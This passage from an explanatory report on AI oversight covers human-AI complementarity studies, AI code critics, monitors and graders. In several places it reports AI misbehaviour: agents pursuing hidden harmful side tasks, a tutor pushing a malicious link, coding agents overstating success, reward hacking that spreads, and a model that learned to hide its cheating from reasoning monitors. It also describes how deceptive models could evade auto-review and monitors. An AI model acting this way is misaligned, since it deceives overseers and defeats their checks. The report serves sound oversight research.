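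One unbounded check is whether an AI has recommended a safe yearly catch for a lake. Suppose the fish stock grows by rP(1 − P/K) tonnes a year, where P is the current stock, K is the most the lake can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of K, so the largest catch the lake can sustain is rK/4. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, that is 1,000 tonnes a year. An AI that recommends catching 1,000 tonnes has done the arithmetic correctly, but if the lake supports only 9,000 tonnes, the limit is 900, and catching 1,000 every year will eventually wipe out the fish. Recalculating won't reveal this danger, so the student has to know that the formula gives the maximum sustainable catch with no safety margin, that estimates of K are uncertain, and that a sensible answer is therefore a range below the limit. Osano thinks students learn this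 by working through the equation themselves.

Pocket calculators are the obvious counterexample, since the feared collapse in numeracy never happened. Osano replies that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because a calculator can do only a narrow part of the work. It can't choose a model or write a proof, so students still had to learn how. An AI can attempt all of this work, and a novice often can't tell when it has gone wrong.

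A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Osano cites, gives this some support. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without a tutor built on the AI model GPT-4. Compared with students who never had the tutor, those with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse in a later exam without AI. A version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower exam scores.

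Osano concludes from this that people should learn to do a kind of work before routinely delegating it, and should delegate only as much as they can independently verify. The second rule is too strict as a general rule, because people can also rely on a producer they have good reason to trust. The first assumes that students can't learn to check work without first doing a good deal of it by hand, which Osano admits is unproven. The success of the hint-giving tutor suggests that AI might teach the same understanding in another way.

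### Freed effort, and work that is also exercise

In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, the writer Andy Masley disputes the idea that people who hand over some of their thinking will think less. The title refers to the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. A new car factory, for example, creates work for mechanics, who need tools. Masley thinks cognition is similar, because answering one question raises others, and people who spend less effort on routine matters have more left for those questions. An analyst who no longer writes code by hand can spend that time asking whether yield per hectare is the right measure.

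This is a good answer to the fear that people will stop thinking altogether, but a weaker one to Bainbridge, who worried about particular skills. The number of jobs in an economy can grow even as a particular skill, such as shoeing horses, becomes rare. If people lose the skill they need to catch the AI's errors, thinking more about other things won't replace it. Masley also makes an exception for thinking that builds knowledge a person will need later, but those cases are hard to recognise in advance.

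In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes work from exercise by comparing moving heavy boxes at work with lifting weights in a gym. At work only the result matters, so people should use a forklift if they have one, but people go to the gym for the lifting itself. Schneier's students write policy memos as exercise. Nobody needs the memos, so having an AI write them wastes the students' time. Writing an instruction manual is work, so an AI can do it if it can do so reliably.

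In a comment on the essay, a reader called Lambda objects that most paid tasks both produce a result and teach the person doing them. A programmer who tracks down a bug also learns how the rest of the code works, and misses that lesson if an AI finds the bug. Schneier himself illustrates the objection, because he needed years of writing before he could spot a polished memo that makes no sense. The distinction between result and learning works well for a school essay or a warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether to delegate the routine work of a junior lawyer or analyst.

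Such tasks are better counted as both, with a value for the practice as well as the result. In the customs example, a declaration costs the firm £110 by hand and £43.80 if an AI prepares it and a colleague catches 80% of the errors. If the firm considers each declaration separately, it should never do one by hand. But suppose a colleague who never prepares declarations gradually gets worse at checking them, until the catch rate is 20% and each declaration costs £97.20, or £9,720 for a hundred. If preparing five of the hundred by hand is enough to keep the catch rate at 80%, the total is £4,711. The practice would just pay for itself even if the catch rate would otherwise have fallen only to 75%, since a hundred declarations would cost £4,825 without it.

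The five is a guess, and nobody seems to know how much practice keeps a checker sharp. No practice is needed for tasks where a program does the checking, as with formal proofs. Where people do need practice, a firm can't count on them to do it unprompted. Schneier talks to his students about work and the gym in every class, and they still use AI, partly because they fear looking bad beside classmates who do. Bainbridge suggested that operators in industrial plants run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator where that wasn't possible.

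## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI

Practice can maintain a reviewer's skill, but some parts of overseeing AI are hard even for practiced reviewers. Few people could read a long record of an agent's actions and reliably tell whether the agent was hiding something. Researchers have therefore tried giving reviewers an AI assistant, an approach called scalable or amplified oversight. They hope for complementarity, meaning that people and AI together judge better than either does alone.

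Complementarity is possible only if people and AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use three measures of how much there is to gain:

- The opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong.
- The risk is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right.
- The ceiling is the accuracy of someone who always picks whichever answer is right. It equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity.

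Suppose people and an AI each judge the same 100 answers. Both are right on 55, only the people are right on 10, only the AI is right on 15, and neither is right on 20. The people score 65% and the AI scores 70%. Combining their judgments could raise the score to at most 80%, a gain of 10 points over the AI alone. This maximum gain equals the smaller of the two counts where only one side is right. If both scored 70% by judging the same 70 answers correctly, combining them would gain nothing.

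Getting near the ceiling requires a way to tell who is right. A router is a rule that decides, item by item, whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. If a router in this example uses the people's answers on six of the ten items that only they get right, and on four of the 15 that only the AI gets right, accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. If it instead uses the people's answers on four of the ten and six of the 15, accuracy is 68%, which is worse than using the AI alone.

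### What usually happens when people and AI decide together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

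When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. For example, in one experiment people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and an AI 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's predictions scored 69%, less than if they had accepted every prediction. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

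If so, this is discouraging for oversight, because reviewers most need help with the tasks they are worst at. Oversight also consists largely of choosing between options, such as safe and unsafe, and human-AI combinations did worse on such decisions than on creating content. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The average may hide an effect of learning. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people got both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but with explanations and no feedback they did 0.31 worse. The 0.30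 could be due to chance, and none of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. But the gap fits the finding of Jones and colleagues that students came to distrust a bad AI only when somebody told them the right answers.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Results tend to be better when people and AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals with AI systems were more accurate than professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

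### Showing the evidence or the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both routing and assistance at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a sentence written by the company's chatbot was accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from the chatbot's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence.

The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times per sentence, with the majority verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, while people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

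When the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, Jain and colleagues used the people's majority verdict instead. This applied to only 280 sentences, of which the AI got 60.5% right and the people 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. People who were clearly worse than the AI overall could still improve on it, because the router used them only where the AI was weak. (The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes it look slightly larger than it would be on new ones.)

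They then tested whether help from the AI would make people better at judging those 280 sentences. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's work. Individuals without help scored 67.3%. Those who saw only the search results and quoted passages scored 73.3%, and no other form of help led to a statistically significant improvement.

The reason becomes clear when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right. Where it was right, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this. Showing two opposing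 cases, as in a one-round debate, neither misled people nor helped them, perhaps because it gave them twice as much to read as any other form of help.

People can check a quoted passage even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, just as a manager can look up a contract clause.

When a larger group used the evidence, majority votes on the 280 sentences were 84.5% accurate and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals working without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and sending them the hard sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new reviewers may therefore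 need retesting once they have some experience.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

Fact-checking suits this approach because the web often contains the evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of work, using 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert science, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. About 420 people and the AI model GPT-5-mini answered the questions.

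The study tested routing each question to either the AI or people on 952 questions, after excluding one source on which the AI was almost perfect. The AI scored 68.9%, and people scored 49.9% by majority vote. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router would have scored about 78%. The best router scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone, and the study was much too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

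On the deception questions, the AI was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so a router could not make use of its confidence. The worst results were on SHADE-Arena, a set of records of agents that may be secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The AI was confidently wrong there about 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. The final comparison used 122 questions. In the first kind, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance, and they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from people accepting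 correct answers that the AI could have supplied without a reviewer.

Xu and colleagues read individual questions and concluded that suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check. For example, people who saw a suggested answer to a question about a long story knew what to look for in the text. On tedious tasks, such as working through deeply nested logical expressions, people given a wrong suggestion seemed tempted to skip careful work they would have done alone.

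The other kind of help was subtask delegation. The AI split each question into about nine parts, answered those it had high confidence in, gave the rest to a person, and assembled a final answer. This worked best on factual questions that needed several separate lookups, though there were only 20 of them. Accuracy on these was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. On 16 questions about long stories, delegation raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI had answered nearly every part itself and also scored 62.5% alone, so the people added nothing. On 12 expert science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%.

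The assistant also got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor that was supposed to give gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The assistant split the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, none of which concerned the tutor's behaviour. Random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the subtasks seem to have left out the original question entirely. The health agency ran the same risk when it split up its vaccination review.

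### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help for work closer to AI oversight. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Reviewers had to judge, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. In all, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, three for each item under each of three conditions:

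1. Raters had no help.
2. They saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without its confidence.
3. They worked through subtasks from Gemini 3 Flash, which also explained how each subtask bore on the overall question.

Without help, the raters' most common answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), Sonnet was right and the raters wrong on 15.5% (the risk), and at least one was right on 78.0% (the ceiling). If their errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been about 22%, so people and AI often struggle with the same items. The opportunity may still be larger than in ordinary work, because the researchers picked datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave people room to contribute.

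Pairing Sonnet with a second AI, Gemini, gives a lower ceiling on the test items (74.9%) than pairing it with people (79.1%). The people were slightly less accurate than Gemini, but their mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's.

Help barely changed people's overall accuracy, but it changed which items they got right. The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. The figures for items the AI got right were calculated from the other figures and rounded.

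| | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, split by Sonnet's answers | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, split by Gemini's answers | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Sonnet was right on about two thirds of the items, so a seven-point gain on those roughly cancelled a 16-point loss on the rest. Judged only by the first column, Gemini's help looks mildly useful, and people who used it did slightly better than Gemini alone, which scored 63.4%. But an organisation that already has the AI's answers wants reviewers to catch errors, and reviewers with either kind of help corrected about two fifths fewer. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity also shrank from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect router could have reached only about 72%.

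Results differed widely between datasets. On 120 items about bias, which concerned when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On the 58 test items, Sonnet scored 84.5%, while people scored 37.9% alone and about 70% with help. Deferring to the AI made people more accurate, but using its answers directly would have been more accurate still.

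On factual questions, by contrast, Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant had no web search, while people working alone may well have looked things up, since they got about 80% of the test questions right. Those who saw the candidates seem to have accepted a guess instead of searching. Help also made people worse at recognizing when a detailed plan for a robot was unsafe. Accuracy on these unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

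Including a correct answer in the list did little to stop people from choosing a wrong one. In one conversation, an AI gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three raters without help called this deceptive, which matched the label. The three raters with help saw one candidate answer that called the reply truthful and another that correctly called it deceptive, and two of them chose the first. Across that dataset, when Sonnet favoured a wrong answer and the list also included a right one, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so they must have found its case for the wrong answer more convincing.

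These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But a skill difference alone would not easily explain the pattern, because a weaker group should do worse everywhere, and the groups with help did better where the AI was right.

The researchers required labels to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. If a label is wrong and the AI is right, the study counts the AI as wrong and anyone who agrees with it as misled. The researchers found at least one apparent case of this, in which raters with help called an agent's behaviour suspicious, contrary to the label, and the record did contain the data theft that the AI had described. Such cases would exaggerate the harm, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Each kind of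 help also used a different model, so the study can't show whether candidate answers or subtasks are the better method.

### Why routing fell short

Shi and colleagues tested routing between people and AI in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Routing did slightly better when they pooled all the test items. Choosing between unaided people and Sonnet according to which gave more consistent answers raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, still far below the ceiling of 79.1%.

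Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when an AI makes the same mistake every time. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, but the router chose Sonnet's answer because Sonnet had given it in all five attempts. These are among the errors an overseer would most want people to catch.

Routing by the type of question might avoid this. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people caught social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned these and similar patterns into instructions for an AI router that read only the question. The router did better than the AI alone on one set of deception questions and worse on cultural ones. On average it scored about a point lower, which could be due to chance. Patterns from one set of tasks may not carry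 over to another.

The fact-checking router succeeded because the AI was usually less confident when it was wrong, and because people did better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. Either condition may fail elsewhere, so an organisation would have to test both on its own tasks before relying on a router.

### Easier checking or a ready-made answer

On factual questions, quoted evidence raised accuracy by six points in the DeepMind experiment, while candidate answers lowered it by 26 points in the later study. The studies used different questions, models and people, so the difference has several possible causes. But the DeepMind experiment also produced both effects with a single assistant. People could check a sentence more easily when the assistant showed them the evidence it had found, and they still had to reach their own verdict. When it added its conclusion, they gave up some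 of the correct judgements they would have made alone.

The useful assistant makes the output easier to verify, and its own scope is narrow because it only finds evidence and leaves the decision to someone else. It still has to do that job reliably. In the DeepMind experiment, software confirmed that the quotes were word for word, but nothing ensured that they were representative, so a deceptive assistant could mislead reviewers by choosing which passages to show.

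Routing adds another reason to keep the human judgement independent. If the AI's answer is already available, a reviewer who reads it and then gives the same answer contributes very little, however accurate they are. A less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes can contribute more. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for people's judgement before showing them any advice, but they haven't tested this. Doing so brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound trial, but doctors gave the final answer in that trial, whereas a router could use their first answer directly.

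To find out whether an assistant helps, an overseer has to measure reviewers' performance separately on the items the AI gets wrong, which requires knowing the correct answers. Jain and colleagues expect correct answers to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and suspect that for some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get them.

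## Which oversight tasks can be handed over, one by one

An overseer can sometimes check an AI's answer without knowing the right answer in advance. If an AI reports that a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, a programmer can type in "O'Brien" and see what happens. But if the AI reports that it found no faults, the programmer has no specific case to test and can only search the program again or rely on how often the AI catches faults.

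Suppose 20% of code changes contain a serious bug, and an AI reviewer catches 70% of those and never raises a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance of a serious bug is 7%. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the chance is 15%, but the clean review looks the same. When the AI does report a bug, a programmer can confirm it by reproducing it, without knowing the catch rate.

This asymmetry is a reason to trust an AI to raise alarms before trusting it to clear things to go ahead without another check. But some alarms are hard to confirm. If an AI reports that a chatbot's reply is subtly manipulative, two experts might disagree about whether it is. And if people stop checking wherever the AI raises no alarm, as students with the automated cockpit aid often did, they are in effect letting it give clearance, even though nobody decided that it should.

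Much of the routine work of overseeing AI falls into five tasks:

| Task | Reliability | Verifiability | Scope | Cost of a miss | What an AI can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in an output | Good on code, less certain elsewhere | High for a reported bug | One piece of work | The flaw reaches users unless another check finds it | Reporting flaws, clearing low-risk changes |
| Writing tests and searching for bad behaviour | Unknown for failures nobody has thought of | High for a recorded failure | Open-ended | Developers release a model with a hidden fault | Drafting tests, searching |
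| Screening AI activity | Good on known kinds of misbehaviour | High for an alert, low for silence | One question, very varied inputs | Misbehaviour continues | The first pass, with audits |
| Grading training answers | Varies by subject | High with an answer key | One score, repeated very often | Training reinforces the error | Subjects with answer keys |
| Describing a model's internal workings | Little evidence | Moderate, by experiment | From one component to the whole model | Depends on who relies on it | Proposing descriptions to test |

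### Finding flaws in a given output

One oversight task for an AI is to critique a single piece of work, usually a program. A person can check each comment by reading the passage it refers to or running the code. Later tests may still reveal a bug the AI missed, so a miss is often acceptable.

In 2024, OpenAI built an early critic of this kind, CriticGPT, by training a version of GPT-4 to find mistakes in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The paid contractors whose ratings helped train ChatGPT sometimes overlooked such mistakes. To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write the kind they ranked highly. Since the contractors knew about at least one real bug in each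 program, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors reviewing alone, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone. They did better than most assisted raters in the later safety studies, perhaps because a programmer can test a comment by running the code.

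CriticGPT worked on single answers and was not suitable for everyday use. Its successor, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, is part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and can read and run a whole code base. It should post a comment only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

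Suppose a comment about a real bug saves £100, checking any comment costs £5, and a false alarm costs another £10 in lost trust. The comment is worth posting if it has more than a 14% chance of being correct. A comment about a typing error that would save only £6 needs a 94% chance. OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate to avoid false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many of them. But a reviewer that withholds doubtful findings gives less assurance when it posts nothing.

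Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence about the comments it makes but not about the bugs it misses, since a reviewer that overlooked nine bugs in ten could get the same score. Trębacz and colleagues also found that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix. That is more direct evidence about missed bugs, although other improvements at the company might explain it.

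Developers can train a critic without human ratings. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when its comments led another model to correct its code. This method requires a way to check that the correction worked, which is readily available for code but not for, say, advice on which research to fund.

### Writing tests and searching for bad behaviour

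A developer might ask an AI to invent and run tests in which a new model could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions. If the AI reports that the model deleted a user's files, the developer can read the record and repeat the test. To check the test itself, the developer can run it on one model known to behave well and another trained to misbehave, and if both pass, the test isn't detecting the misbehavior.

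A miss can be serious, because the developer may release a model with a fault that nobody knows about. The search is also open-ended. An AI can write 10,000 tests overnight and still leave a whole kind of failure untested.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one AI finds 30 faults and another finds 20, with ten in common. The second AI found ten of the first one's 30 faults, or a third. If it also found a third of all the faults, the total is 60, of which the two AIs have found 40 and missed 20. But if both tend to find the same easy faults, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 15 in common, the same calculation gives a total of only 40, so just five would seem to remain.

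OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limitations. To find unknown failures in real use, OpenAI has also had reasoning models read conversations for signs that a model had failed its user, including signs the user gave unconsciously. For example, someone who asks the same question three times in different words probably didn't get a useful answer. This method can't easily find failures that please the user, such as flattering but bad financial advice.

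### Screening large volumes of AI activity

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a month, and 100 of these involve serious misbehaviour, such as copying customer data to an outside server. If reading one session takes 15 minutes, reading them all would take 250,000 hours, the full working time of about 1,600 people. The company instead has an AI monitor that flags 90% of the bad sessions, and people review only the flagged ones. Their workload depends mostly on how many harmless sessions the monitor flags:

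| | 0.1% of harmless sessions flagged | 1% of harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Hours of human review | 270 | 2,520 |
| Bad sessions missed | 10 | 10 |

Harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by about 10,000 to one, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer would meet a real case only once in about 28 hours of work. People stop looking carefully when real cases are that rare. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 30% of the real alerts, the company would catch 63 of the 100 bad sessions instead of 90.

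The company can check every alert, but it can't see the ten sessions the monitor missed. To estimate that number, it can plant sessions it knows are bad. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 90, the catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. Since reviewers confirmed 90 real cases, there were probably between 95 and 110 in all, so the monitor missed between five and 20. This estimate holds only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

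Random audits avoid that assumption, because people read a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag. But they are a weak check on rare events. Reading 1,000 sessions would take 250 hours, almost as long as reviewing all the alerts at the lower false-alarm rate, and would almost certainly find none of the ten misses. By the 3/n rule, finding no misses in 1,000 sessions is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or about 3,000 bad sessions. To rule out 20 misses with 95% confidence, people would have to read about 140,000 sessions.

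Audits work much better for common problems that nobody thought to plant. Zhang found that coding agents severely overstated their success in around 2% of real sessions. If the company's monitor did not flag this problem, an audit of 1,000 sessions would find about 20 cases. The company could also audit the sessions where misses are most likely. If the monitor gives each session a score, and half of the ten misses are among the 5,000 highest-scoring sessions that it did not flag, reading 1,000 of those would find one miss on average, compared with 0.01 for a random sample of the same size.

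OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI tests it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. The layers make it practical to examine suspicious cases closely, but their misses can add up. If each layer forwarded 95% of the bad sessions that reached it, people would see only about 81% of all bad sessions.

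According to IT Brief UK, an earlier version of the system screened tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them staged by OpenAI's own testers, and no real conversation set off the most serious kind. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, so the cases they report are probably easier to detect than misbehaviour an agent has hidden. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one leading developer's monitoring, and the developer then widened its coverage.

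### Clearance within limits

Some companies already let an AI approve actions, but only certain ones. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands without access to the internet. Anything beyond that used to require either a person's approval or a setting that removed the limits. People got tired of approving actions, so some removed the limits, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users approved in advance every command that began with "python".

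OpenAI therefore added a second AI that decides on these requests, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing AI approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three, so people had to decide three times instead of 720.

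On artificial test cases, the reviewing AI refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions in three kinds of attack that hide malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Letting through about one overreaching action in ten would be unacceptable if nothing else limited the damage. Here the sandbox handles most actions, and the likely alternative to the reviewing AI is a tired person who approves without reading. According to the paper, the system guarantees nothing and does not defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

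Meta uses AI to clear code changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that the system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use, and that these caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of code that people had reviewed. The system sorts changes by risk, so the changes left for people were probably more dangerous to begin with, and the difference in rates doesn't show that the AI reviews code fifty times better than people do. A fair comparison would randomly send some low-risk changes to human reviewers.

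### Grading answers used in training

An AI grader scores a model's attempts during training. People can compare a sample of the scores with an answer key or with experts' marks. But missing a problem does more harm here than in code review, because a model that gets full marks for cheating learns to cheat more.

The cheating may also spread to other behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used openly available models to reproduce earlier experiments on this. Models that learned to cheat in training behaved very badly on some other tests, but not consistently across all tests.

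Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive grader during training, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there than avoiding false alarms. They separately train the reviewer that developers see, and warn that a single checker might do both jobs badly.

A grader can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, where models sometimes state that they are going to cheat. *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could detect cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, in this way. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. With light training, lowering the score whenever the reasoning mentioned a shortcut produced more capable and better-behaved agents.

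In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts went wrong when it accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

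If the signs in the solutions track the true amount of cheating, 100 cases at the start would have become 126 by the end. Cases mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned cases rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious terms would have concluded that cheating had more than halved. Even a careful reading of the reasoning would have missed over a third of the cases, up from about a ninth.

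This small run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. A check can lose its value when training rewards a model for passing it, which is a reason to keep at least one good check out of the training score.

### Describing a model's internal workings

Researchers can also ask an AI to explain what goes on inside another model. For example, the AI might report that one component of the network becomes active when the text involves deception. Researchers can test this by showing the model new passages, or by switching the component off and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

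A description can pass such a test and still mislead. Suppose the component is active on 90% of deceptive passages and 5% of honest ones, which looks like a good match. If only 1% of ordinary text is deceptive, about 85% of the component's activity will be on honest text, so most of the time it must be responding to something else, perhaps any mention of secrets.

The harm from a missed error in the description depends on how people use the description. A researcher looking for ideas loses an afternoon, but a developer who treats it as proof that a model has no hidden aims could release a dangerous system. "No component represents deception" is also a "nothing found" claim, and it is very hard to check because the model might represent deception in a way the AI did not look for.

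There is much less evidence on how well AIs interpret a model's internals than on how well they review code. OpenAI's monitoring system uses activation probes, small detectors for particular patterns in a model's internal activity, as its first layer. A probe that raises alarms can be useful even if nobody fully understands what it detects, because people can read the flagged session. But the usefulness of probes doesn't show that an AI can explain a whole model correctly.

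### Are AI checkers too trusting?

AI checkers often rely on other tools, which can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI code auditors notice such errors. They used pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw repaired, and gave the auditors notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. An auditor could detect either kind of error by reading the code. For example, a note might state that line 12 checks whether a number is negative when it does not.

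The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Two other models did 19 points worse with false assurances than with true notes. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. With them, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions instead of 67%, apparently because it looked for the check that was reported missing and found it.

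The auditors trusted notes that gave false assurances. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, close to the 79% for false alarms. So it could usually detect a false assurance, but it often didn't check without being asked. This resembles human automation bias. An overseer especially needs to catch false assurances, because nobody else is likely to notice them.

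Telling the auditor to treat assurances as unverified claims raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% in a first test. On new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Checking the claims in a separate step was more dependable. When deepseek-chat first checked every claim and then did the audit with the refuted claims marked, its detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66% on functions it had not seen before. For a second model, the rise from 78% to 84% could be due to chance.

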